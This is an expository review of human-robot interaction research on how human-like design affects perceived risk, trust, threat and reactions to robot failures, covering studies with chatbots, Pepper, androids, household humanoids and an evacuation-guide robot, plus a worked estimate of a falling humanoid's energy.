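Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied human-likeness and perceived risk with a simulated chatbot rather than a robot. They had 1,256 people, most of them American, ask it how to invest their savings. The researchers varied the chatbot's name ("David" or a code), its image (a photo of a person or a picture of a computer) and its writing style (friendly or procedural). After getting a recommendation, participants rated how human the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its advice, all on seven-point scales.

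Reani and his co-authors separate cognitive trust, the belief that an adviser is competent and reliable, from affective trust, the sense that it is warm and caring. They propose that a human-like design lowers perceived risk mainly through cognitive trust, in three steps:

1. The design makes the adviser seem more human. The friendly style added 0.29 points of perceived human-likeness and the photo about 0.20, while the name made no difference.
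2. People who find the adviser more human trust its competence more. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with 0.22 points more cognitive trust.
3. People who trust its competence more see less risk. Each extra point of cognitive trust went with 0.32 points less perceived risk.

Multiplying the figures in steps 2 and 3 shows that, through trust, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.07 points less perceived risk. The friendly style added only 0.29 points of human-likeness, so it would lower perceived risk through trust by about 0.02 points, which is negligible on a seven-point scale.

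Human-likeness was also linked to risk separately from cognitive trust. Among people who trusted the adviser's competence equally, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.15 points more perceived risk. The two links add up to about 0.08 points more perceived risk per point of human-likeness, so people who found the adviser more human thought its advice slightly riskier overall, even though they also trusted it more.

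In the paper's results, only cognitive trust reduces perceived risk. Affective trust went with slightly more perceived risk in one analysis and had no clear link to it in another. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, according to which both kinds of trust reduce perceived risk.

The evidence that trust lowers perceived risk is also only correlational. The researchers assigned the designs at random, but they did not significantly change either kind of trust. Steps 2 and 3 therefore compare people who formed different impressions, often of the same chatbot. Someone who likes AI in general might see the adviser as human, trust it and think its advice safe, without one judgement causing another. Reani and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that trust reduces perceived risk.

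The link between human-likeness and perceived risk varied with how much people said they knew about investing. Among those who said they knew little, each extra point of human-likeness was associated with 0.09 points less perceived risk through cognitive trust, and there was no clear link apart from trust. Among those who said they knew a lot, the reduction through trust was 0.06 points, and a direct increase of 0.16 points outweighed it. The researchers suggest that knowledgeable people may take a warm tone as a sign of salesmanship or weak analysis. Participants rated their own knowledge on a single question, so the groups may differ in confidence as much as in expertise.

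If the same pattern held for humanoids, a friendly robot would most reassure the people least able to judge its advice. That is far from certain, because all the factors the researchers measured together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in perceived risk, and the only risk studied was losing money.

### Unease at the bank

A human-like appearance might also make people uneasy and so make the robot seem riskier. Aubel, Pikturniene and Joye (2022) tested this in *Risk Perception and Risk Behavior in Response to Service Robot Anthropomorphism*. They asked 293 people to imagine handing a robot their ID card at a bank and investing money with its help. Each person saw one of four pictures. Three showed real robots: the machine-like Ethon 2, Pepper, and an android called Erica. The fourth showed a real person, whom the researchers presented as a robot.

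Participants rated their unease and four kinds of risk on seven-point scales. The four included psychological risk (worry about using the bank), functional risk (unreliable service) and time risk (slow service). Participants also made six choices between a safe investment and a gamble, on a six-point scale where higher scores meant more risk-taking.

| | Ethon 2 | Pepper | Erica | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
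| Unease | 3.86 | 3.58 | 4.35 | 3.76 |
| Privacy risk | 3.66 | 3.10 | 3.88 | 3.64 |
| Psychological risk | 3.69 | 3.27 | 3.84 | 3.49 |
| Functional risk | 3.85 | 3.87 | 4.26 | 3.89 |
| Time risk | 2.93 | 2.98 | 3.57 | 3.01 |
| Risk-taking | 2.53 | 2.44 | 2.68 | 2.54 |

Of the four kinds of risk, only privacy risk differed significantly across the pictures. People were least worried about their personal information with Pepper, which looks more like a person than Ethon 2 does but would not be mistaken for one. They rated Pepper's privacy risk about half a point lower than Ethon 2's, but rated the two robots practically the same on functional and time risk.

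Aubel and colleagues argue that unease explains the difference between Pepper and Erica. Erica made people more uneasy, and uneasy people saw more of all four kinds of risk. This resembles the uncanny valley, except that participants rated the two robots about equally human. On a scale that combined looking like a person with seeming to have free will and intentions, Erica scored 2.68 and Pepper 2.63. Something else about Erica, such as her expression in the picture, may have caused the unease.

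That unease predicted psychological risk is also unsurprising, because the two scores partly measure the same feeling. People were asked how uneasy they felt about the robot and whether they would worry when using the bank. The link between unease and privacy risk is more informative because it connects a feeling about a robot with a belief about how well a bank looks after its customers' data.

None of the pictures changed how much investment risk people took. The researchers printed the odds and returns next to each choice, so participants had little reason to let the robot's face influence them. A customer who gets a vague recommendation from a robot might respond differently.

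Aubel and colleagues advise banks to use robots like Pepper and describe them as viable substitutes for human tellers. Their experiment can't support a comparison with human tellers, because participants were told that the person in the fourth picture was a robot.

The results of the bank experiment and the David experiment are compatible, because a human-like design could make a machine seem more competent and also make people uneasy. Which effect is stronger could depend on the design and the viewer. Reani and colleagues summarise earlier work by Kim and McGill in which gambling machines with human features seemed riskier to people who felt powerless but less risky to people who felt powerful.

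### Robots that seem too similar to people

Someone can fear what robots will do to humanity without expecting any robot to injure them. *Blurring human–machine distinctions* (Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, 2016) explains this fear using research on human groups. People like their own groups to be distinct from others, and they often react harshly to impostors. An android could be a kind of impostor because it can look human without being human.

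The researchers showed people pictures of mechanical robots (including one shaped like a snake and one on wheels), humanoids and androids, and measured how much damage people thought each kind could do to humans as a group and to human identity. People expected the most damage from androids, less from humanoids and the least from mechanical robots.

In the first of two studies, which had 182 participants, the robots' appearance explained how much damage people expected from them, but how much of a mind people thought they had did not. In the second, people also judged that androids blurred the line between humans and machines the most, and this judgement explained why they expected more damage from androids.

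This is some of the best evidence that a humanoid seems more threatening than a robot without a human shape. But people may also have imagined the robots doing different jobs, such as a snake-shaped robot crawling through pipes and an android replacing a person at a reception desk. They might have worried about the android's role as well as its face.

In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) varied what people believed robots could do. They made four versions of a short documentary about robots and showed one to each of 311 Americans. Each version included an interview with either Nao or the android Geminoid HI-2. In some versions, the robot and the narrator said that the new robots could outperform people at tasks such as weight-lifting and chess. In the others, they said only that the robots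 could do these tasks.

The android made robots in general seem more threatening than Nao did, but only when the film said that they outperformed people. Viewers who heard this claim were also less willing to support robotics research if they saw the android rather than Nao. Without the claim, the two robots did not differ significantly in how threatening they made robots seem, and support for research was, if anything, slightly lower after the interview with Nao.

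An android may therefore need to seem both human and superior to cause much alarm. If so, appearance alone would explain only part of people's fear, and a system without a body might threaten human identity too. Ferrari and his co-authors cite Kaplan's argument that people stopped thinking of chess as a typically human skill once machines could play it. The experiment is ten years old, and people who now use AI that outperforms them at some mental tasks may assume that a robot can do so too, even if nobody tells them.

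Yogeeswaran and colleagues measured threats to identity separately from "realistic threats", but their measure of realistic threats combines jobs, safety and resources. A person could score high because they expect to lose their job or because they expect a robot to attack them. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the android made people more afraid of injury.

People also misjudged what the robots could do. In a pilot study, 85 people watched the interviews in which the robots described their abilities, then rated how capable each robot was of lifting heavy objects and playing sports. Nao averaged 5.71 out of 7, about the same as the android. Nao is small enough to stand on a table, but the researchers had filmed both robots to look similar in size.

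### Why a trust score is not a risk score

Studies that compare a humanoid with a speaker usually measure trust, so their results are not direct evidence of how dangerous people think the robot is. Trust concerns whether something will do its job or has good intentions, while perceived risk also depends on how bad the harm would be. People can trust a chainsaw to cut wood and still think it dangerous, or distrust a horoscope app without fearing it.

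Trust scores and perceived-risk scores can be almost unrelated. In the David experiment, the correlation between cognitive trust and perceived risk was −0.12, so differences in cognitive trust accounted for only about 1.4 per cent of the differences in perceived risk. Affective trust had a slight positive correlation with perceived risk (0.08).

Biswas and Murray (2026), in *How Embodiment Shapes Trust and Engagement*, had 71 people play rock-paper-scissors with Pepper and with Amazon's Alexa. Pepper's average score was higher for trust (4.18 against 3.87), and the gap in engagement was about twice as large (4.30 against 3.65). Participants said that Pepper's gestures and expressions made the game feel fairer, which makes sense because players normally watch each other's hands. However, trusting a robot to play fairly is different from feeling safe near it, for example on a staircase.

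Participants in the same study were more worried about privacy with Alexa than with Pepper. Biswas and Murray attribute this to Alexa's lack of a body and its reliance on remote servers. A robot can also send recordings to a server, and a mobile one can carry its camera into another room. If people worry less about privacy because a robot has a face, they may be underestimating this hazard. Replacing Alexa with Pepper could also make people worry less about privacy and more about collisions, but the study did not compare their fear of being hurt.

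A larger experiment, *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024), measured trust and perceived safety separately. Its videos showed a travel assistant called Otto helping a customer plan a holiday. Otto was either a speaker or a humanoid robot called Epi, and had one of four voices. About 100 people watched each of the eight versions.

Otto's body did not significantly affect trust or perceived safety. The voice did not significantly affect trust either, but people felt less safe with an old-fashioned synthetic voice than with a modern AI-generated one. These results exclude a fourth voice, a human recording edited to sound robotic, because many participants found it unclear or unpleasant.

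The finding that the body made no difference is not a reason to feel reassured about a heavy robot at home, because the safety scale measures how anxious, agitated or surprised people feel, not how likely they think an injury is, and viewers saw the robot only on video. The humanoid body also didn't make Otto seem more human. Viewers rated the speaker as slightly more human-like, perhaps because Epi's face led them to expect more than the robot could do. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people feel more or less safe with a robot that seems more human.

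### Humanoids in the home

Two studies of household robots appear to reach opposite conclusions. According to The Debrief's *Would You Trust a Robot with Your Secrets?*, researchers at the University of California, Merced, and Pennsylvania State University showed people three humanoids and one robot with mechanical appendages. People trusted the mechanical robot less with valuables, information, pets, children and elderly people. The researchers thought this was because it seemed less intelligent, likeable and alive. It made no difference whether the humanoids looked male, female or neutral.

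The Debrief concludes that household assistants should have humanoid features to earn people's trust. By its account, the study included only one non-humanoid robot and no smart speaker, so it can't support such a general claim. People may have disliked that particular robot.

Radka, Layne and Cakmak (2025) found in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* that people tended to prefer machines without a human shape. At the University of Washington, they used AI to generate pictures of a humanoid helping older people with eight tasks. For each task, they also made a picture of a machine designed for it, such as a stairlift, a robot vacuum cleaner or an arm that helps with dressing. They ran two online studies, with 40 and 36 people.

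Of the 40 people in the first study, 18 preferred a set of special-purpose machines overall, 15 preferred one humanoid and 7 had no preference. In the second study, 58 per cent put the special-purpose machines first. The choice depended heavily on the task. In the first study, 28 people chose the stairlift over a humanoid that would carry them, but for help with dressing, 22 preferred the humanoid and 13 the robot arm.

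Dressing shows why people should be asked about each kind of risk separately. In the second study, people felt about equally safe with the humanoid and the arm, but they were significantly more worried about privacy with the humanoid. Some disliked its blank black face, and one wrote that "it reminds me heavily of a security camera". Others worried that someone could control such a robot remotely.

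This seems to conflict with the finding from California and Pennsylvania that people trust humanoids more with information, but the questions were different. A person may think a clever-looking robot would keep a bank password safer and still not want it to watch them undress. Cleverness could strengthen both attitudes, since a robot that understands what it sees could also spy more effectively.

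People rated the special-purpose machines significantly safer than the humanoid on five of the eight tasks, and never rated the humanoid significantly safer. They still felt fairly safe with the humanoid, except when it carried someone on the stairs. Participants feared it might stumble, run out of battery or malfunction, and one wrote, "I would absolutely not in a million years want this."

These safety ratings are probably too favourable to both kinds of machine. Participants were told to assume that the robots had passed extensive testing and had US Food and Drug Administration approval, and several gave this as a reason for feeling safe. Radka and colleagues also point out that a picture can't show people what it is like to stand near a six-foot moving metal object. When the researchers asked a panel of six people with disabilities whether they would like a humanoid's help with everyday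 tasks, all six said no.

The studies don't isolate the effect of the human shape, because the special-purpose machines were also smaller and more familiar. People could also think a stairlift is a better way to get upstairs without finding a humanoid frightening.

People in the second study were also more negative about robots' effects on society than about their effects on them personally. They mostly disagreed with negative statements about robots at a personal level (a median of 2 on a five-point scale) but agreed with negative statements about robots and society (a median of 4).

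### How much energy a falling humanoid releases

How dangerous people think a robot is is separate from the harm it can do to them. For example, the energy of a robot's fall depends on its mass and height, not on whether it has a friendly face.

Suppose a humanoid is 1.8 metres (about six feet) tall and weighs 60 kilograms. These are round figures for illustration, not one manufacturer's specification. Suppose also that its weight is spread evenly from head to foot, that it topples like a felled tree with its feet in place, and that its motors do nothing to slow the fall. Its centre of mass then drops from 0.9 metres to roughly floor level. The energy released is the mass times the strength of gravity times the drop:

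60 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 530 joules

| What falls | Assumed mass | Drop of the centre of mass | Energy released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker, off a kitchen counter | 1 kg | 0.9 m | 9 J |
| Humanoid the size of Nao | 5 kg | 0.3 m | 15 J |
| Light six-foot humanoid | 30 kg | 0.9 m | 265 J |
| Heavier six-foot humanoid | 60 kg | 0.9 m | 530 J |
| Wardrobe of the same height and mass | 60 kg | 0.9 m | 530 J |

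The heavier six-foot robot releases about 35 times as much energy as the Nao-sized one, although both are humanoids. Experience with the small robots used in most laboratory studies may therefore be a poor guide to how people should behave around a large one.

A person in the way would not absorb all of this energy, and the robot might hit them before it reaches the floor. Under the same assumptions, the heavier robot's head is moving at about 17 kilometres per hour when it is one metre from the floor, roughly the height of a four-year-old. By then the robot has released about 235 joules. How badly it would injure a child depends on which part hits them, how hard that part is and how much of the robot's weight is behind it. A real robot might bend its knees or put out its arms, which could make the fall gentler or hit someone otherwise out of reach.

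Looking like a person adds nothing to the energy of a robot's fall, but some parts of the human shape do affect the hazard. A tall robot on two small feet is easier to tip over than a low machine on a wide base, and a walking robot can fall somewhere its owner did not expect. A manufacturer could reduce this hazard by putting the same torso and face on a heavy wheeled base, or by making the robot lighter.

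Falls are only one way a robot can hurt someone. The model that controls it can also make an unsafe decision, such as giving a child the wrong medicine, and that doesn't depend on the robot's shape.

The people who refused to let a humanoid carry them downstairs were worried about a real hazard. A 70-kilogram person who falls the full height of a 2.5-metre staircase loses about 1,700 joules of potential energy, and the robot might also land on them.

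## How people react when a humanoid robot fails

The people who refused to let a humanoid carry them downstairs were imagining a failure. When a robot actually fails, people may hold it against a humanoid more than against another machine. Suppose the homework robot tells a child that three quarters of 64 is 46. One parent might shrug, as they would if a smart speaker got the sum wrong, while another might never let the robot help with homework again. Whether the second parent is overreacting depends on what we compare the reaction with.

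### Two meanings of "overreact"

One possible benchmark is how people react to another machine. A researcher could measure how much people trust a humanoid and a comparison system, have both make the same mistake, and then measure trust again:

excess loss of trust = trust lost after the humanoid's failure − trust lost after the same failure by the comparison system

These invented figures, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how it works:

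| | Trust before | Trust after | Trust lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Smart speaker | 60 | 45 | 15 |

The excess loss is 30 − 15 = 15 points, so people overreacted to the humanoid's mistake. A negative figure would mean they were more forgiving of the humanoid than of the speaker.

People in this example still trust the humanoid slightly more than the speaker after the mistake, so a researcher who measured trust only afterwards would miss the overreaction. People also trusted the humanoid more to begin with. If trust in it had dropped from 80 to 60, it would still have lost 5 points more than the speaker, although both would have lost a quarter of their initial trust. Researchers therefore need to report the starting levels as well as the losses.

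The other benchmark for overreaction is whether the reaction leaves people worse off. Suppose a shopper knows that a robot gives correct directions nine times out of ten. One wrong answer shouldn't surprise them much. If they give up on the robot and ask passers-by, who are right only seven times out of ten, they have overreacted, even if they would have given up on a speaker just as quickly.

A strong reaction can also be reasonable when nobody gets hurt. If a 60-kilogram robot falls and narrowly misses a toddler, the parents learn that it could hurt their child next time. Their reaction should match the harm they can now expect, not just the harm that occurred. By this standard people can also underreact, for example by continuing to rely on a robot after it has proved faulty. But the standard is hard to apply in an experiment, because researchers have to decide how much a mistake should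 reduce people's trust.

### Rudeness, failed tasks and danger

People may react differently to a robot's social slips, failed tasks and physically dangerous failures. Interrupting someone is a social slip, which *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* defines as departing from the expected script of an encounter or using the wrong social signals. Bringing the wrong soup is a failed task, and falling on someone is physically dangerous.

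One fault can belong to more than one of these categories. *To Err Is Human(-oid)* (Choi, Mattila and Bolton, 2021) describes Churi, a robot assistant at the Henn-Na Hotel in Japan that mistook guests' snoring for a request for help and repeatedly woke them up. An engineer would call this a recognition error, but a guest woken several times may think the robot is rude.

*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2018 review, found that almost all the errors researchers had examined were technical, and that only a few studies had looked at breaches of social norms. Evidence about physical danger is the hardest to get, because ethics boards would not approve an experiment in which a heavy robot is dropped next to a volunteer.

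### Why a human-like body could hurt or help

One prediction is that people will be more disappointed when a human-like robot fails than when a plain machine does. A face and a friendly voice lead people to expect that the robot will understand them, so a failure falls further short of what they expected.

The opposite prediction is that people forgive a robot more easily when it is human-like, because they make allowances for one another that they don't make for machines. In four experiments reported in *To err is human* (2021), customers got angrier at a self-service machine's mistake than at an employee's. Empathy softened their anger at the employee but not at the machine. People might extend some of that empathy to a humanoid, but the experiments compared machines with real employees, and people may still see a robot with a face as a machine.

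A robot could also benefit from forgiveness and suffer from high expectations at the same time. Which effect is larger could depend on the kind of failure.

### Angry customers and a chatbot called Jamie

The clearest measurements of raised expectations come from a text chatbot, which has no body. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) asked people to imagine they wanted to buy a camera and had questions for the company's chatbot. Some dealt with "the Automated Customer Service Center" and others with "Jamie", which had a picture and called itself "I". Both versions gave the same vague information and then passed the customer to a human. On a seven-point scale, the 171 people in the analysis rated how effective they expected the chatbot to be, and later how effective it had been.

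| | Service Center | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effectiveness | 4.94 | 5.50 |
| Effectiveness afterwards | 4.09 | 3.88 |
| Shortfall | 0.85 | 1.62 |

Replacing trust with expected effectiveness in the formula gives an excess loss of 0.77 points. Most of that, 0.56 points, comes from people's higher expectations of Jamie. Their ratings of the two chatbots afterwards did not differ significantly.

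About half the participants read a version of the story designed to make them angry, in which the company kept them on hold and passed them between employees. These people were less willing to buy the camera after dealing with Jamie than with the Service Center (2.73 against 3.57). The chatbot's design made no significant difference to the other participants. Crolic and colleagues argue that Jamie's shortfall disappointed everyone but that only angry customers wanted to punish the company for it. It is clear from the data that Jamie fell further short of expectations than the Service Center did. It is less clear that the raised expectations affected angry customers more than calm ones, because the statistical test of that difference was not significant.

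Another of their experiments suggests that anger has a different effect from sadness. Angry customers gave Jamie, the human-like chatbot, 2.09 stars out of five and the plain chatbot 2.58. In a version with sad customers, Jamie got 2.53 stars and the plain chatbot got 1.90. When the chatbot solved the problem, its human-like design had no significant effect on what angry customers thought of the company.

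Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 real conversations with a phone company's chatbot, which had a woman's name and a cartoon portrait. When customers used angry words, the more often they called the chatbot by its name, the less satisfied they tended to be. The researchers treat use of the name as a sign that a customer saw the chatbot as human-like. But a customer might also type the name out of exasperation, and the chatbot's mistakes may have caused some of the anger.

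In a further experiment, a warning removed the penalty for being human-like. Some participants read beforehand that the chatbot would do its best but that they shouldn't get their hopes too high. They expected about as much of Jamie as of the plain chatbot (3.73 against 3.83), while participants who weren't warned expected more of Jamie (5.34 against 4.53).

The results from these failed tasks show that a name, a picture and the word "I" can raise expectations. A robot's head and arms might raise them further, or might add little if the machine already talks like a person.

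### Inattentive service and the wrong order

Choi and colleagues compared a humanoid with a less human-like robot. In a pilot study, 96 people each saw a picture of one robot and rated how warm and competent it seemed. The humanoid seemed warmer but not significantly more competent. In the main experiment, 205 people imagined that one of these robots had served them in a restaurant and had either been inattentive or brought the wrong order.

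| Seven-point ratings | Humanoid | Other robot |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, no failure (pilot) | 4.54 | 3.36 |
| Warmth after inattentive service | 2.16 | 2.79 |
| Warmth after wrong order | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| Satisfaction after inattentive service | 2.46 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction after wrong order | 2.85 | 2.48 |

The pilot used the same pictures and the same questions about warmth, so its ratings can serve as a rough baseline. Measured against it, the humanoid's warmth rating fell 2.38 points after inattentive service, while the other robot's fell 0.57, a difference of 1.81 points. After a wrong order, the humanoid's rating fell 0.98 points more than the other robot's. These figures are approximate because they compare different groups of people.

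The humanoid seemed about as warm as the other robot after bringing the wrong order, so its extra loss of warmth only erased its initial advantage. After inattentive service, it seemed colder than the other robot. This fits Choi and colleagues' argument that people expect good manners from a humanoid and mind more when it lacks them.

The evidence on satisfaction is less firm. People were 0.59 points less satisfied with the humanoid than with the other robot after inattentive service, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). They were slightly more satisfied with the humanoid after a wrong order, though this difference could easily be chance. The difference in satisfaction between the two robots did vary significantly with the kind of failure.

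Two later experiments, one set in a restaurant and one at a hotel desk, used animations of slow, inattentive service and gave mixed support. In the restaurant, 57.6 per cent of people would return after the humanoid served them badly without an explanation, compared with 82.8 per cent for the other robot. At the hotel desk, satisfaction without an apology was nearly the same for both robots (3.58 and 3.83). Nobody in these studies waited for a meal, and people who are hungry might care less about a robot's warmth and more about getting their food.

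### Evidence of forgiveness

De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, found support for the opposite prediction. In three experiments, people received advice from a computer, an avatar (a character on a screen) or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined less when the adviser was more human-like, which de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience. The effect was stronger when people were more uncertain.

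The advisers gave bad advice but weren't rude, so the result concerns failed tasks. None of them was a robot. The slow decline may also matter, since people might excuse a human-like adviser's occasional mistakes for a while but react sharply to a sudden blunder.

*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* describes a replication in which sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice was always right at first and always wrong by the end. Trust fell differently depending on the adviser, but the experiment provided little evidence of trust resilience for any of them.

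This is close to the experiment that the formula requires, because the robot and the speaker gave equally unreliable advice on the same task. It casts doubt on a general "forgiveness bonus" for human-like machines. But it doesn't show that people overreact to robots, and people have little reason to get upset with anyone during a vocabulary exercise.

Some robots become more likeable when they make mistakes. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a workshop report, summarises a study by Nicole Mirnig and her colleagues in which people liked a robot significantly more if the researchers had programmed it to make mistakes than if it performed flawlessly. In earlier work, Maha Salem and her colleagues found that people liked a humanoid more when some of its gestures contradicted its words, although they did worse at the task it was helping them with.

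People can like a robot without trusting it. A parent might find a clumsy robot endearing and still not let it carry the baby. The errors in these experiments were harmless, which makes them easier to laugh at. The workshop report notes that people often smile when a robot makes an error, but a smile can mean embarrassment as well as amusement. Both studies compared a robot that made mistakes with one that did not, so they can't show whether people find a humanoid's mistakes more endearing than a wheeled robot's.

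### When Pepper starts interrupting

A study led from Drexel University tested how people react when a humanoid robot that has been good company starts to behave badly. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) measured people's reported trust, decisions, brain activity and levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. Two of the researchers, Ewart de Visser and Frank Krueger, had also worked on the trust resilience experiments.

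In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper. With half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh" while listening. With the others, it said the same things but stayed motionless. A hidden operator controlled both versions from a script.

Each man had three sessions with the robot, and every session had the same three parts:

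1. They chatted for four minutes about subjects such as travel, food or superpowers.
2. The man chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one.
3. He ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's criticism, and could then change his ranking.

Pepper behaved sensibly in the first two sessions, but in the third it made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices with bad logic, interrupted, and asked the man to repeat himself. These were mostly social mistakes, although the bad logic also made its advice worse. The researchers measured its influence by how often the men changed a decision to match its suggestion.

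Before the errors, the men engaged more deeply with the expressive version of Pepper. After the errors, reported trust fell sharply for both versions, and the robot's influence fell by more than half. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis based on video experiments, similarly suggests that people base trust more on how well a machine performs than on how human-like it looks or acts.

It is less clear whether the expressive robot lost more trust than the motionless one. Topoglu and colleagues write that an expressive design can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust". But four of the researchers also wrote a popular account, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), in which they say that errors damaged both trust and the robot's influence, whether or not the robot was expressive. They say expressiveness changed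 how people's brains handled the errors.

The main evidence for a difference is a chain of associations that appeared only with the expressive robot. When that robot made errors, two areas at the front of the brain became more active and more closely coordinated. People use these areas to notice broken norms and work out others' intentions. Men whose brain areas were more closely coordinated had more oxytocin, those with more oxytocin trusted the robot less, and those who trusted it less followed its advice less often. The researchers think the hormone was a sign of wariness.

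A chain like this can exist even if men lost no more trust on average with the expressive robot. Suppose every man with the motionless robot lost 20 points of trust, so oxytocin could not predict who lost more. If men with the expressive robot lost between 0 and 40 points, depending on their oxytocin, their average loss could still be 20. The chain would show that people reacted differently to the expressive robot, but not that they reacted more strongly on average.

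The researchers call the analysis behind the chain exploratory, and each version of the robot had only about 25 participants, all young men. The errors also came in the last session, when people may have been tired of the robot anyway. Topoglu and colleagues checked for this with analyses in which the order varied. The results were in the same direction, but the support was weak.

The brain activity is also open to interpretation. *Using fNIRS to assess the effects of robot errors on social cognition*, an early report on eight participants by Topoglu, Joshi and colleagues, found more activity in one of the same brain areas when Pepper did *not* make errors. The researchers took this as a sign that people were engaging socially with a robot that worked properly. More activity during errors was later interpreted as a sign that people saw a mistake as rude. Both interpretations may be right,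 but activity in that area can't by itself show that someone feels a robot has been rude to them.

The dissertation *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026) suggests that the setting matters, because working towards a goal with a reliable robot engages these areas, while a conversation in which people are judging the robot draws attention to its errors. It also describes a study in which the robot switched between good and faulty behaviour over four consecutive days. People who met the faulty robot first reported more rapport when it improved.

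Everyone met Pepper, which is the most important limit for judging the effect of a human-like body. Without a smart speaker or a wheeled robot making the same remarks for comparison, nobody can tell how much the shape contributes. The motionless Pepper had the same head, arms and face as the moving one, yet the researchers say that people treated its errors more like mechanical glitches. That suggests that nods and gestures matter more than shape.

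### Ping, Pong and the dropped blocks

If people react to a robot's failure as they would to a person's, they need to decide who was responsible. *Meet My Sidekick!* (Moore, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would divide the blame between two characters presented by one robot. The study used the Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with an arm, a gripper and a camera for a head, and analysed the responses of 36 people.

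A third of the participants met a single character called Ping. Another third met Ping and Pong, who shared control of the whole robot. The rest also met both characters, but Ping controlled the head and wheels and spoke from that part of the robot, while Pong controlled the arm and spoke from a ten-dollar speaker on the wrist. The robot then failed at some tasks. It dropped a block while sorting, and it swept a half-finished pattern off the table while arranging blocks with the participant.

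| Whom people blamed for the sorting mistakes | Participants |
|---|---|
| One character | 12 of 12 blamed Ping |
| Two characters sharing the robot | 8 of 12 blamed both |
| Separate characters for head and arm | 8 of 12 blamed Pong |

The pattern was similar when the robot ruined the arrangement of blocks, but the difference was no longer significant. Moore and colleagues think this was because the robot had to turn its base as well as its arm, so Ping seemed partly responsible.

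Blaming Pong did not clearly protect Ping's ratings. When there were two characters, their average competence rating fell from 4.82 out of 7 before the failures to 3.78 after the sorting task, and the main analysis found no evidence that dividing up the body changed this. Several people had mixed up the names. When the researchers corrected for this, they found that Pong's reliability rating had fallen from 4.53 to 3.10, while Ping's had not clearly changed. They present this finding as preliminary.

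They also found no evidence that people lost trust in the robot when it had only one character. This surprised them, but that group had 12 people, so they could easily have missed a real loss of trust.

People can blame one part of a robot even when it has no face or legs, as they did with the Stretch 3, which is not a humanoid. A company could exploit this by giving a robot's least reliable component a separate name. Moore and colleagues suggest something similar to preserve trust in the rest of the robot. That would be reasonable if the arm were unreliable and the speech software were not. But if both relied on the same faulty software, customers would keep trusting a system they should doubt.

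### Apologies, explanations and human help

Choi and colleagues also tested whether a robot could make up for slow service. Some viewers of the hotel animation heard the robot apologise for the delay. In the restaurant animation, some heard it explain that the power had gone out that afternoon.

| Satisfaction after slow service | Humanoid | Other robot |
|---|---|---|
| Without an apology | 3.58 | 3.83 |
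| With an apology | 4.51 | 3.69 |
| Without an explanation | 3.59 | 4.38 |
| With an explanation | 5.04 | 4.46 |

An apology and an explanation both worked for the humanoid, but neither made a significant difference for the non-humanoid robot. The explanation raised the share of people who would return to the humanoid's restaurant from 57.6 to 85 per cent. Choi and colleagues argue that people believe a humanoid can be sincere, so an apology makes it seem warm again.

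A human-like design may make people less forgiving of a robot that says nothing after it fails, but more forgiving of one that apologises. A study that tested only one of these cases would give a misleading answer about whether people overreact to humanoids.

In another experiment, with 212 people, the robot always apologised, and in some cases a human employee then apologised too. The employee's apology raised satisfaction with the less human-like robot's service from 3.42 to 4.61. With the humanoid, satisfaction rose only from 4.00 to 4.27, which was not statistically significant. A hotel with a box-shaped robot may gain more than one with a humanoid from having an employee nearby when something goes wrong.

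These apologies followed a single instance of poor service. People might tire of a robot that keeps apologising for the same mistake. The title of *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, a June 2026 study of robots that take the wrong action, suggests that politeness has limits. In de Visser and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, human-like attempts to repair trust largely erased the differences between the computer, the avatar and the human, so a plain machine that says the right things might regain trust as well as a human-like one. Ayaz and colleagues want to test whether apologies would also help an expressive Pepper.

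An explanation can also make people too forgiving. The restaurant robot's story about a power cut made customers more satisfied without making the service faster. If the story was untrue, they were wrong to forgive the robot so readily.

### Following a faulty robot through smoke

None of these failures put anyone in danger. Filmed accidents with humanoids can provoke strong public reactions, but there seems to be no experiment comparing how people react when a humanoid and a non-humanoid robot make the same dangerous mistake. The closest experiment used a staged fire, and its participants reacted too little.

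In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a meeting room. It performed badly on the way for half of them. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm went off. When the robot pointed the way out, all 26 participants followed it, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. In a further test, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave by the way they had come in.

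The robot's earlier mistake had no measurable effect on whether people followed it, which looks like a serious underreaction given the potential harm. In a real fire, a person who follows a robot that navigates badly could die. Pepper, by contrast, lost more than half its influence after making poor arguments about desert islands and paintings.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. People choosing a painting have time to think and an opinion of their own, while people in a smoky corridor want to be told where to go. Some people in the corridor may also have trusted the researchers to keep them safe, much as many of those who got up to hit Pepper with a mallet trusted that the experiment required it. Since everyone in the corridor followed the robot, that experiment can't show whether those who had seen it fail were more reluctant.

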